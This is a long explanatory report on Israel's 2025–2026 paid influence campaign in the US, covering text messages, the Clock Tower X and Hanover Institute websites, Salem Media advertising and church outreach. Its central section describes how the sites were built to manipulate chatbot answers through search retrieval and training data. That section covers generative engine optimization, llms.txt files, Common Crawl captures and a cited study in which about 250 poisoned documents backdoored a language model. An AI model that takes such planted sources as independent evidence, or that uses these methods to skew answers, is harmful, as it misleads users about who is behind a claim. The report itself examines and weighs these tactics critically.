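| Allies for Peace channel on YouTube | The label, in the channel's description | Clock Tower X |
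| FactSignal website | The full label, on the page | Clock Tower X |
| Email from "The Truth about Iran", April 2026 | The full label, in the email | Clock Tower X |
| Email for Allies for Peace, June 2026 | The full label, in the email | Clock Tower X |

The emails are the closest comparison with the texts. They too arrived under the name of a cause, and the June email urged readers to forward it to three friends. But both emails have the label in the message itself, where a reader can see it without following a link. Lack of space doesn't explain the difference, because the sentence that names Clock Tower X and Israel is 83 characters long and a standard text message holds 160. The firm clearly had the wording ready, whether or not the law required it in the texts.

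Most of the recipients who spoke to Responsible Statecraft were confused about who was contacting them and why. Lachlan, a student in Indiana, received a link to an Allies for Peace video and thought he might be texting "some Israeli guy". Bedor worked out the connection only by reading the label on Allyvia and looking up Clock Tower X's registration, which led to Parscale, Havas and Israel.

The conversation in which the sender acknowledged Israel's role shows that disclosure by text was possible. Responsible Statecraft doesn't report whether the recipient had asked. Asking did not always lead to disclosure, since Bedor asked who Emma was and received only the group's name and a link.

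## Websites written for chatbots

The text messages often included a link to Allyvia, one of about ten websites that Clock Tower X publishes for Israel. Few people seem to visit the sites otherwise. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train "AI" Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza* (2026) reports that most of them get a few hundred visitors a month and argues that their main audience is chatbots. In August 2026, Piro, another of Israel's contractors, used the same approach for a website styled as a think tank. Reporters have found several chatbots citing pages from both firms, but their tests were too small to show how often this happens.

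### How a web page gets into an answer

A web page can reach a chatbot's answer through retrieval or training. In retrieval, the chatbot looks up web pages after the user asks a question. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026), a strongly anti-Israel article with a careful technical section, describes this process using the AI companies' own documents. ChatGPT's search feature turns the question into one or more queries, sends them to search providers and reviews the results. It may search again before it writes an answer with links. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot work similarly, using Google Search and Bing respectively. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also searches the web in real time. A new page can therefore appear in answers soon after a search engine finds it.

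Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, and a model can later reproduce facts and opinions from that text without looking anything up. Much of the text comes from crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages automatically. OpenAI has one crawler for its search feature and another for pages it may use in training, and a website's owner can allow one and block the other. Developers also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the Drop Site article, reports that the archive supplied 80 percent of the training text for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

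Retrieval is much easier to observe than training because chatbots usually list the pages they have used, so anyone can check the links. Developers don't normally publish which pages are in their training data, and a model can't reliably trace a sentence back to the page it came from. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, who wrote the Drop Site article, worries more about training for this reason. When a chatbot repeats something from its training "it won't even cite the sources", he said in The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). A page also takes longer to have an effect through training, because a developer must first build and release a new model.

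Clock Tower X's contract requires the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", but doesn't specify whether to do this through training or retrieval. "GPT framing results" isn't a standard term, but presumably means getting ChatGPT and similar chatbots to present a subject in a certain way. Ynet and other outlets initially took the phrase to refer to training, but the firm's later work was aimed largely at retrieval.

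The contract also calls for monthly search engine optimization, and the Washington Examiner reports that under the contract the firm's performance is judged by "sentiment movement" among the people its content reaches. That measure is hard to apply to chatbots, because Clock Tower X can't see who reads an answer or what they thought beforehand.

### The Clock Tower X websites

Published counts of the sites range from seven to eleven. The Washington Examiner named all eleven that it found in March 2026:

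| Site | Subject |
|---|---|
| Allyvia | Benefits of the US-Israel alliance for Americans |
| Paxpoint | Israel's commitment to peace |
| Fact Signal | Fact-checking of claims about Israel |
| Feeding You Fiction | Fact-checking of claims about Israel |
| Truth About Iran | Criticism of Iran |
| Compassion Pulse | Human costs of war, in stories critical of Israel's enemies |
| Cognitura | How radical groups recruit members |
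| Justorium | Law |
| Econora | Economic cooperation between the US and Israel |
| Innovascope | Israeli technology |
| Culturavia | Cultural links between the US and Israel |

Each site has its own name and purpose, so they look like separate organizations until a reader reaches the label at the bottom of the page. A chatbot that compares several sources could also treat one client's argument as agreement between independent sites. None of the published tests has checked whether this happens.

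Some articles go well beyond the sites' mild descriptions of themselves. One asserts that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organizations, and another casts doubt on the Israeli military's killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl, in 2024. Shaw found that after the first strikes on Iran, the sites presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights and connected antiwar protesters to funding networks linked to the Chinese Communist Party. They also carried articles claiming that Iranians had celebrated the strikes.

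### Market Brew's imitation AI platform

Market Brew, the company in which Parscale's firm invests, helped design the sites. It works in generative engine optimization, the attempt to make pages more likely to appear in AI answers. Gadi Evron, an Israeli cybersecurity executive, told Ynet that search engine optimization involves mapping the websites that shape search results, while generative engine optimization involves mapping the sources that influence AI responses.

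According to Axios, the team wrote content to suit the way ChatGPT and similar platforms select information. The team ran tests on its imitation AI platform and concluded that AI systems are most likely to pick up information that is well sourced, factual in tone and tightly organized.

Academic work gives this some support. NoonPost describes a paper, first released in 2023, that tested about 10,000 queries and found that adding citations, statistics and quotations to a source could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to about 40 percent. The gain was 37 percent in a trial on Perplexity. The paper measured how prominent a source was in the answers but didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

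Market Brew's experiment is weaker evidence because it shows only how its imitation of the platforms behaved. The real platforms keep their selection methods largely secret and change them often. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were incorporating information from the sites but declined to provide data.

Careful human readers also look for the qualities that the team identified, and a chatbot will often be right to favor them. But a writer can add footnotes and a neutral tone to an unbalanced account.

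### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website belonging to Piro, a New York media production company with its own contract from Havas. The Jerusalem Post (2026) found two work orders in Piro's filings. One, from April 2026, is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for video production. The other, from July, is for a $100,000 "Fact-Based Content Initiative". Politico, which first reported on the institute on 14 August, linked it to the smaller order.

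The Guardian counted 124 reports on the site, dated from 6 to 14 August and totaling more than 560,000 words. On 12 and 13 August alone, Hanover published 73 reports with almost 354,000 words. If the $100,000 order paid for all 124 reports, they cost about $800 each.

The institute doesn't appear to exist as a legal entity. It has no physical address and names no staff, and its reports have no bylines. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes the explanation on Hanover's site that findings should stand on their sources and that the subject attracts harassment. Writers on Israel and Gaza do face harassment, but that wouldn't prevent an institute from giving an address or naming a director.

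All but one of the headlines begin with a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The reports have summaries of key findings and lists of frequently asked questions, which give a chatbot short passages to extract. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, told Responsible Statecraft that language models favor statistics and strong citations, "which these articles all have" (*Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*, 2026).

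The site also had an llms.txt file, which describes a website's contents for language models. The first version was the standard file of Res, a company that promises to get its clients cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini. The file didn't mention Hanover. The Guardian saved a copy on 13 August, and Hanover later replaced the file with its own.

Res's founder, Hai Tran, had registered in July as a subcontractor to Piro for a flat fee of $50,000. Res advertises that it published about 70 pieces for a cybersecurity client over six weeks and, by its own measurements, raised the share of relevant questions for which chatbots cited the client from 14 to 75 percent. Piro advertises "content engineered for how LLMs [large language models] evaluate credibility."

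Hanover's reports are heavily sourced, and some go against Israel's official position. One describes the evidence that foreign funding of universities causes antisemitic incidents as weak, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that explanation. The slant is mostly in how the reports treat accusations against Israel. The Guardian found 20 that note no court has ruled on a claim of genocide or apartheid, and 55 that attribute casualty or aid figures, Israeli or Palestinian, to "a party to the events". Each caveat can be fair, but repeating them this often leaves the impression that little about Gaza can be established.

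The reports also repeatedly bring up antisemitism. Hanover cited one study of antisemitic comments on European media outlets' Facebook pages 454 times in 88 reports, including ones on land registration and the Gaza death toll. Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) found the narration of the YouTube videos it studied "essentially free of antisemitic tropes", but its conclusion raises the possibility that the videos contribute to antisemitism.

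### Whether AI wrote the reports

Responsible Statecraft tested 12 random Hanover articles with the AI detector GPTZero, which classified 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. 404 Media tested three Hanover articles with another detector, Pangram, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written.

AI detectors estimate how closely a text resembles the output of language models, and they can mistake formulaic human prose for it. Neither outlet reported testing comparable articles from an established think tank with the same software, which would have helped rule out such an error. Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* could not independently confirm that AI had written the reports. Still, two detectors gave nearly the same result.

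The speed of publication also suggests AI, but less strongly because Piro could have prepared the reports earlier. Writing the output of 12 and 13 August in those two days would have taken almost 90 people working full-time at 2,000 words a day each. At the same pace, about 11 people could have written the reports over the 26 days from the July work order to 14 August. The evidence as a whole makes heavy use of AI very likely. Hanover acknowledges using a language model to analyze the YouTube transcripts, though not to write the text.

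According to The Guardian, Hanover published nothing new between the first press reports and 26 August. A similar site, IsraelFact.com, soon followed. Thakker (2026) reported in *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* on 22 September that Israel also funds it and that it had published at least 119 articles in a month, each with a question as its headline. He describes the site as part of a $1 million effort. Piro's two work orders also total $1 million, so Piro may be behind this site too.

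### Tests of chatbot answers

Reporters at seven outlets have asked chatbots questions and looked for the two firms' sites in the answers. In the spring, the Washington Examiner and Axios found no citations of Clock Tower X's sites. Drop Site found several in July. Politico then found citations of Hanover. The Jerusalem Post and Midlane (2026) ran similar tests with different results. Midlane's article, *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, appeared in the British outlet Novara Media. The Guardian asked about Hanover by name.

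| Date (2026) | Tester | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Washington Examiner | Prompts meant to bring up Clock Tower X's sites | No citations in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude |
| April | Axios | Israel and Hamas, in wording from one of the sites | No citations in ChatGPT |
| July | Drop Site | Whether more military cooperation with Israel benefits the US | Perplexity answered "Yes", with Allyvia as its top source; Copilot also cited the network |
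| July | Drop Site, via NoonPost | Benefits of technological cooperation between the US and Israel | Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity used the network's sites |
| August | Politico | Neutral questions on Gaza, the Israeli army, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | ChatGPT and Perplexity repeatedly cited Hanover |
| August | The Jerusalem Post | Whether the Israeli army is the most moral army | Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover; Claude and Gemini did not cite it; Grok used no sources |
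| August | Midlane | Questions similar to Politico's | No citations in ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity |
| August | The Guardian | New research from the Hanover Institute | ChatGPT linked to four reports and warned about the institute |

Axios describes a single search. The other outlets published their results without the number of trials, so nobody can calculate how often any chatbot cites the sites.

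A single citation shows that a page can get through a chatbot's search and selection, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a chatbot cited the network in a fifth of its answers on a subject, five answers in a row would all omit it about a third of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, a tester would need about 59 answers without a citation. The results from March and April are therefore compatible with fairly frequent citations.

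The tests also don't show that the campaign became more successful between April and July. The Examiner and Axios didn't test Perplexity or Copilot, which produced Drop Site's clearest results. Of the three chatbots in the Examiner's test, only Gemini cited the network in July, and it may have been answering a very different question.

Drop Site's questions were favorable to Clock Tower X, because Allyvia's purpose is to promote the idea that cooperation with Israel benefits Americans. On an ordinary question about Gaza, the firm's pages compete with a vast number of news reports. Politico's result is stronger evidence because its questions were neutral and on central subjects, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026) and other accounts. But some questions in these tests closely resembled Hanover's headlines, and users who phrase things differently may get other sources.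 For example, the Jerusalem Post's question about the "most moral army" is almost word for word the title of a Hanover report.

Midlane's failure to reproduce Politico's result doesn't disprove it. Chatbots give different answers to the same question from one session to the next, and his article came out a week later, when search engines also returned press coverage of Hanover.

Even a reliable count of citations wouldn't measure influence on the answers. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" to the question about military cooperation without Allyvia, perhaps by relying on US government pages. NoonPost describes a suitable experiment in which the same question is asked many times, with the source available and with it blocked, and the answers are compared. No one has published such a test for either firm's sites.

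### The evidence on training data

Drop Site also searched for Clock Tower X's sites in Common Crawl, using Anthropic's Claude to query the archive's monthly snapshots and checking a sample of the results by hand. It found 912 captures between January and June 2026, including 220 of Paxpoint, 158 of Allyvia and 108 of Fact Signal. The Guardian, which counts only seven sites, found 294 entries in the July index. That is nearly twice Drop Site's monthly average of 152 for January to June, though the two outlets may have counted differently. Hanover wasn't in the July index because it published its reports after that crawl closed.

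When Common Crawl captures a page, it becomes available to developers, but they choose and filter what they take from the archive. No developer has said whether it used these pages, which are a tiny part of an archive of billions.

Drop Site cites an October 2025 Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to create a "backdoor" in a language model, whatever the model's size. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off; in that study, a rare phrase made the models produce gibberish. Clock Tower X has a much harder task, because it would have to change the answers to ordinary questions about Israel, a subject on which the training data already contain an enormous amount of other writing. The figure of 250 is therefore not a good guide to how many articles the firm would need.

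Drop Site tried to test the models' internal knowledge with questions that didn't appear to set off a web search. According to NoonPost, Drop Site found signs of the network's information in Gemini and Copilot and in some tests of Perplexity, but not in ChatGPT or Claude. Responsible Statecraft later wrote that chatbots "had been successfully trained on data from those websites", but the test doesn't establish that, because some chatbots may search without showing it, and a model could have learned the same arguments from the many other people who have made them.

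The timing is another reason for doubt, because the sites began to appear in Common Crawl only in early 2026, and developers usually stop collecting a model's training data months before they release it. A more convincing test would ask a model without web access about an error or phrase that appears only on Clock Tower X's sites.

### How the label gets lost

Clock Tower X's and Hanover's pages carry the FARA-required label at the bottom, where visitors can read it. A chatbot usually paraphrases the passages relevant to the user's question, and can easily leave out a notice about who distributes the page. The user may then see only the site's name among the links, and neither "Allyvia" nor "Hanover Institute for Public Policy" suggests a foreign government.

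YAC News notes that in Drop Site's test, Perplexity's answer on military cooperation did not indicate that a foreign government had paid for its top source. Drop Site also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli operation, while Perplexity and Copilot did not.

The loss of the label is therefore avoidable, at least when the user names the site. Most users who encounter Paxpoint in an answer won't have asked about it, and a chatbot answering a question about Gaza has less reason to check who runs each source. The Guardian's test of ChatGPT has the same limit, because the question was about Hanover. ChatGPT did warn of "significant controversy" over Hanover's funding and purpose and linked to the Quincy Institute's reporting, which shows that press coverage can supply a warning if the chatbot finds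 it.

Perplexity spokesperson Beejoli Shah told Drop Site that the product gives people citations and links to several sources so that they can read the originals and reach their own conclusions. Cleveland-Stout got a similar answer when he asked the chatbot about Hanover's label, but he asked in The Guardian, "how many people are doing that?"

The wording of the label may matter too. Hanover's label identifies Piro as acting for Havas Media Germany, which acts for the Israel Government Advertising Agency, so a summary that stopped at the first name or two would leave out Israel. The notice on IsraelFact begins "Israel pays for this site", which a chatbot could include in an answer far more easily. None of these notices would help with material a model had learned in training, since it could repeat a claim without any record of the page it came from.

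### Chatbots and other governments' falsehoods

A larger test suggests that chatbots can resist some foreign propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard selected 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. In mid-July they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions and got 180 answers.

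On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the story at the beginning, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. For example, when the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six chatbots corrected the premise. The chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood.

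The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared.

NPR's test is only partly comparable to Israel's campaign because NPR's questions had correct answers, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all the stories. Many of Clock Tower X's and Hanover's pages argue for a position or select evidence in its favor. Whether military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States is partly a matter of judgment, so a chatbot can't debunk Allyvia's answer in the same way. NPR's test also didn't include Perplexity, which cited the Israeli-funded sites more often than any other chatbot in the published tests.

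Some of NPR's findings do apply to the Israeli sites. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, which suggests that poor sources can affect an answer's content as well as its citations. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If the same is true of one-sided material, Clock Tower X has the best chance of influencing answers on narrow subjects that few others have written about. Its success with questions about U.S.-Israeli cooperation fits that pattern.

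### The case for the websites and the companies' replies

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that putting accurate information into search and AI systems is "ethical and critical" because those systems shape public understanding. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said his firm was correcting false claims by Iran that news outlets had failed to check. Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, gave Politico a similar defense. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) quotes him as saying that Israel had hired the firm to counter misinformation with verified information.

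Scott Stouffer, the founder of Market Brew, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly. He said a publisher can only structure and source its information so that the system is more likely to retrieve it, which is "less about changing the conversation" than about making facts eligible to be part of it. That is a fair description of retrieval, and companies use the same methods to sell products. But Israel's contract calls for "framing results", so the client was paying to change how chatbots present the subject.

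Parscale's team believed that AI platforms drew mostly on anti-Israel information. The conservative Washington Free Beacon made a similar complaint in its 2025 article *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News Summaries*. It reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity relied heavily on Al Jazeera, the Qatari state-funded broadcaster, for answers about Israel and Gaza. It also reported that none of the chatbots it questioned listed an explicitly pro-Israel outlet among their reliable sources.

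Its evidence came largely from asking the chatbots which sources they used. ChatGPT produced a "rough breakdown" of the outlets it had drawn on over the previous month. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to a record of its conversations with other users, so the list was probably a plausible guess rather than a count. A sound test would collect the citations from many answers. The complaint could still be right, since Al Jazeera publishes a great deal about Gaza in English and has had reporters there when Israel kept most foreign journalists out. When a chatbot cites Al Jazeera without mentioning its Qatari funding, that raises the same disclosure issue as Allyvia's funding. But Al Jazeera publishes under its own name and readers can easily find out who owns it, while Clock Tower X divides its output among brands few people have heard of.

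AI companies have said little about the Israeli sites. In October 2025 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and others how they prevent such manipulation, and only TikTok replied (*Clock Tower X allegedly hired by Israeli government to create 'pro-Israel' content*). When the Washington Examiner asked in March, OpenAI didn't respond and Google declined to comment. Anthropic said that Claude searches the web with outside companies' tools, so its results can vary, and that the company regularly reviews cases in which low-quality sources reach users and works to reduce them.

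The companies were more forthcoming with NPR, whose questions didn't concern Israel. OpenAI cited its rule that ChatGPT should rely on evidence from reliable sources. Google objected that the test questions were rare and unrepresentative, and said it had already updated some responses. Microsoft said that it bases its answers on search results and encourages users to check the sources. The failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary.

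## Advertising and influence at Salem Media

Clock Tower X's websites attracted few human visitors, but its contract also named Salem Media, which has a large audience and owns radio stations, websites and podcasts for Christians and conservatives. Parscale is Salem's chief strategy officer. The known payments to Salem were for advertising. No published document shows that Israel paid for anything Salem's hosts said, although the contract's wording is loose enough to allow such payments.

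### Salem's audience and political ties

Salem Media Group (2024) reported having almost 100 radio stations, 3,000 affiliates and more than 100 websites. Many of its stations broadcast Christian teaching, and others carry conservative talk shows. Its hosts include Hugh Hewitt, Larry Elder and Scott Jennings, and it owns the news and opinion sites Townhall and RedState.

Salem Media had 82 stations by late 2025, according to The American Conservative's *FARA Filing Shows Plans to Promote Pro-Israel Messaging*. The magazine also quotes Salem's own audience figures of 80 million monthly page views on its websites and 310 million newsletters sent each month to 4 million subscribers. These totals are much larger than the number of people Salem reaches, since each subscriber gets two or three newsletters a day on average.

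Salem has close ties to the Trump family. According to Truthout, Salem announced in April 2025 that Donald Trump Jr. and Lara Trump, the president's son and daughter-in-law, were significant stakeholders. Lara Trump also hosts a Salem podcast. In the Townhall column *Salem Radio Network*, Tradup (2026) calls the radio network a "petri dish for national politics" and a springboard for conservative leaders. Salem owns Townhall, so this description is partly self-promotion.

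Israel had a clear reason to want this audience. When Parscale registered in September 2025, Axios noted that Israel had been losing support among Democrats for years and was starting to lose it among Republicans too, especially younger ones. Salem's podcasts and social media accounts were probably more useful than its radio stations for reaching younger Republicans, since talk radio's audience is mostly older.

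### Executives who are also Israel's agents

Parscale had only recently become Salem's chief strategy officer when he registered as an agent of Israel. Ashley Evdokimo, Salem's vice president for communications, is also registered as an agent of Israel. According to her LinkedIn profile, she joined Salem in September 2025, the month that Israel hired Parscale's firm. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet found that she registered a month later. She also works with Parscale at Campaign Nucleus, his digital strategy company.

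Parscale has an interest on both sides of the purchase because he owns the firm buying the advertising and is an executive at Salem, which sells it. He can bring Salem revenue with his client's money, and he can also raise Israel's concerns with colleagues there without his firm paying for anything. Those conversations would be harder to check than purchases because they wouldn't appear in the accounts. Nobody has produced evidence that Parscale or Evdokimo used their positions this way.

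### The contract and the advertising

The 2025 contract required the "integration of narrative messaging into Salem Media Network properties and aligned distribution channels". This could mean advertisements on Salem's websites, sponsored articles, or talking points for hosts to work into their shows. "Aligned distribution channels" is just as vague, and might refer to other conservative outlets or to the hosts' social media accounts.

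The American Conservative, which generally opposes foreign intervention, thought the wording suggested something subtler than clearly marked sponsored content. It wrote that Salem "may have already begun" to integrate Israel's messages. The clause made that a reasonable worry, but the magazine had no example of a show or article that Israel had influenced.

Salem did not respond when asked whether Clock Tower X would pay it to promote messages and how it would integrate them, according to a Responsible Statecraft report republished by Truthout. The company also gave no comment to The American Conservative or, in March 2026, to the Washington Examiner. The agreement that Clock Tower X filed in June does not mention Salem, so it is unclear whether the clause still applies.

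The firm's May accounts, which list the payment of over $500,000 to Salem Media Representatives as advertising, are the best evidence of what Israel's money bought. The subsidiary existed before this deal, since Salem Communications (2009), as the parent company was then called, listed it among its companies. In radio, a "representative" is usually a firm that sells advertising time for stations, which fits the description of the payment.

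The $500,000 is a small sum for this campaign. At the first contract's average price of $30 per thousand impressions, it would buy about 17 million impressions, a third of the target for one month. The number could be several times higher, because that average also covered other work and web advertisements are often cheaper. Portman Road Strategies received almost ten times as much as Salem for media placement, polling and other services, and much of the campaign's advertising may therefore have run outside Salem. Salem may have received more since May.

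### Advertising or paid opinion

An ordinary advertiser pays for space and supplies the message, which the audience can usually tell apart from the show or article around it. When editorial content is paid for, the money affects what a host or writer presents as their own opinion. Some common arrangements fall between the two.

Salem sells airtime for whole programmes. A case file from the FEC, the US election regulator, describes a 2014 deal in which a Salem station in Phoenix broadcast a one-hour weekly show called "Fair Tax for All" for a weekly fee. Salem Media of Massachusetts' *Time Brokerage Agreement* (2024) is a similar contract with an outside programmer, Dr. Kerry Gelb, who bought time on another station. Such deals are normal in American radio, and Israel could have bought a programme the same way.

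Hosts also read advertisements aloud. *Israel is sponsoring ads on Ted Cruz's podcast. Is that legal?* (Echols and Cleveland-Stout, 2026) describes Israeli tourism advertisements on the Republican senator's show, which iHeartMedia distributes. Cruz's co-host, Ben Ferguson, tells listeners that Israel "isn't a destination; it's a revelation" and urges them to plan a trip. He directs them to "Visit Israel" accounts without mentioning that these belong to Israel's tourism ministry. The advertisements are part of a separate $7 million campaign that began in June 2026. They promote travel rather than a policy, but they show how easily a government's message can sound like a host's recommendation.

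| What a client can buy | Evidence that Israel bought it at Salem |
|---|---|
| Online advertisements | Over $500,000 in Clock Tower X's accounts; Parscale and Salem confirm it |
| Advertisements that a host reads | None published |
| A whole programme | None published |
| A host's or writer's own commentary | None published; the contract's wording could cover it, but Parscale and Salem deny paying hosts for it |

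The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that Salem ran paid advertising. The "ads" mentioned in the accounts could include some that podcast hosts read aloud, but Parscale and Salem described the purchase to the Journal only as online advertising. Invoices or copies of the ads from Salem's sites would show what kind of ads they were.

Spending under a newer contract may be harder to trace. Shaw (2026) reports in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* that Starboard registered in late October 2026 to run a $500,000 influence campaign for Israel. Starboard has also worked for Trump's joint fundraising committee, and it runs a network of conservative news sites. If it used those sites for the campaign, it wouldn't need to buy advertising space, and its accounts might show no separate payment for it.

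### An email about Iran

The U.S. Department of Justice lists at least 38 sets of material that Clock Tower X publicly filed between 29 May and 2 August 2026. One set includes an email that Clock Tower X (2026) sent on the evening of 22 April, during the conflict with Iran, to promote a video advertisement for thetruthaboutiran.com.

The email's subject line is "This is how we keep America safe." It praises American leaders for standing firm and projecting "the full might of our military", and calls this peace through strength and "America First". It accuses Iran of killing American troops and building an arsenal to back up its threats, with money and military support from China and Russia. It then asks readers to watch the new advertisement and share it with friends.

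The email mentions Israel only in the disclosure label, and it doesn't mention Jews or antisemitism, although the firm's stated purpose is a campaign against antisemitism. The writer uses "we" and "our" throughout, as one American addressing others. The label identifies who is behind the message, but it comes near the end, and someone who reads only the sender's name and the opening lines would probably take it for an email from an American conservative group.

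The email's argument about American soldiers suits its audience because it may persuade even readers who doubt that the United States should fight for Israel. The email doesn't mention the alliance with Israel, whereas the sender in Jessica's text conversation openly defended it while also appealing to American interests.

A Cognitura article in the same filings connects Israel with another conservative concern. Citing Fox News, it argues that anti-Israel activists, climate protesters and far-left groups are joining forces against American AI data centers, partly with money from networks linked to China. Cognitura is supposed to be a research site about radicalization, but much of this article is about energy and competition with China.

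The email doesn't mention Salem, and the advertisements on Salem's sites may have been different. The filed copy came from a mailbox at Convergence Media, so it doesn't show how many members of the public received the email. The sender's address belonged to Allyvia, which suggests that the firm's brands shared a mailing system and perhaps a subscriber list.

### Bannon's objection and Salem's reply

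Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a podcast host, asked how a registered foreign agent could be running the second-largest conservative talk network, according to Ynet's account of the Journal article. "Running" is an exaggeration, because David Santrella is the chief executive, but Parscale does have influence over the company's direction as chief strategy officer.

Bannon made a similar complaint about Fox News in June 2025, when he opposed bombing Iran. He attacked the network as "propaganda" and called for a FARA investigation of it, according to Semafor's *Steve Bannon goes to war with Fox News* (2025). He therefore has a political reason to criticize pro-Israel media, and Salem's shows compete with his. His case against Salem is stronger than a general complaint about bias because two Salem executives have registered as Israel's agents.

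Santrella told the Journal that Salem's hosts had built their careers on saying what they think and don't read from other people's scripts. He and Parscale denied that hosts are paid to say anything specific about Israel. Their denials address the suspicion that Israel was buying opinions and are consistent with the known payments, but they don't fully address Bannon's question about Parscale's place in the company's management. An executive can affect which guests appear or which stories get attention without giving a host a script.

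Many of Salem's hosts supported Israel long before the contract, so their support now is weak evidence of Parscale's influence. The American Conservative points to two such hosts, Dinesh D'Souza and Josh Hammer. D'Souza wrote on X that "anti-Israel pundits" are not the base of Trump's movement or of the Republican Party. Hammer compared conservative critics of Israel to a fox in a henhouse and warned that they could destroy the Republican coalition.

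The Journal observed that Salem's hosts sometimes echo one another, but this doesn't prove that the campaign influenced them, because people who work for the same network and follow the same news often do. A better test would compare how often the hosts discussed Israel, and what arguments they used, before and after September 2025. It would also need to include similar hosts at other networks, because the war with Iran increased coverage everywhere. If phrases from Clock Tower X's material appeared much more often on Salem's shows than elsewhere, that would be good evidence of influence. No one has published such a comparison.

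Even this test could miss an effect. Many younger Republicans became more critical of Israel, and pressure from management could have kept a host from doing the same. His shows would then sound the same as before.

### The sale to WaterStone

Salem changed owners while the contract was running. On 12 May 2026 it announced that WaterStone, a Christian nonprofit in Colorado, would buy the whole company. WaterStone already controlled 49.5 percent of the votes. The FCC approved transfers of control over Salem stations on 8 July (*Public Notice*, 2026), and Salem announced the completed purchase on 20 August (Salem Media, 2026).

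WaterStone paid $1 a share, about 250 percent more than the market price before the announcement, which implies that the shares had been trading at about 29 cents. It bought all the outstanding common stock, presumably including any that Donald Trump Jr. and Lara Trump still held.

The connection to Parscale is Tim Dunn, the oil billionaire who founded Jackson Parker's Florida branch with him. Dunn leads the Hexagon Foundation, which gave WaterStone $70 million in 2025 and is WaterStone's largest institutional donor, according to Cleveland-Stout and Sweet. He also strongly supports Israel and chairs the Christian advisory board of the Israel Allies Foundation.

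Dunn is therefore an important backer of Salem's new owner, but no published document shows that his foundation's gift was meant for the purchase or that Israeli money helped fund it. In Barrett Media's *Salem Media Purchased By WaterStone* (2026), the founding Atsinger and Epperson families say they sold after a ten-year search for a successor to continue their work.

The timing also makes it less likely that the Israeli contract led to the sale. The investor site Channelchek reports in *Salem Media's $1.00-Per-Share Buyout Signals a New Era for Mission-Driven Media M&A* that the acquisition process began in earnest about two years earlier. If so, it was under way about a year or more before Israel hired Clock Tower X.

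Salem stopped being a publicly traded company after the purchase (The Desk, *Salem Media completes sale to WaterStone, ending public company run*, 2026). Salem will probably publish less about its finances as a result, but Clock Tower X must still disclose what it pays Salem on Israel's behalf.

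## Celebrities, churches and paid influencers

Salem gave Parscale's firm an existing Christian audience, but two smaller contractors that Israel hired in 2025, also through Havas, had to find their own. Show Faith by Works planned to send advertisements to churchgoers' phones in four states, and Bridges Partners planned to pay influencers to post about Israel. Both plans drew wide coverage, but there is much less evidence of what the firms did afterward.

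### The plan from Show Faith by Works

Chad Schnitger founded Show Faith by Works in July 2025. He also heads the California chapter of the Faith and Freedom Coalition, a conservative Christian political group, according to The Washington Spectator. On 27 September, Show Faith by Works (2025) filed a plan to reverse low approval of Israel among American evangelicals. The plan proposes to build positive associations with Israel while "linking the Palestinian population with extremist factions".

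Staff in California, Arizona, Nevada and Colorado would visit churches and Christian colleges, and hire students to run tables on campus. Pastors would receive packages with maps, information about church trips to Israel, and short videos to play during morning announcements. Guest pastors would get a stipend for recording messages, some in Spanish, Vietnamese or Russian. A trailer called the "10/7 Experience" would use virtual reality headsets and a recreation of the Nova music festival to show visitors the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

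On the registration form, Schnitger described the political purpose as giving Christians a more favorable view of Israel and encouraging them to visit. The slides he attached also list arguments against a Palestinian state, including that Palestinian and Iranian goals are "not land-focused, but genocidal".

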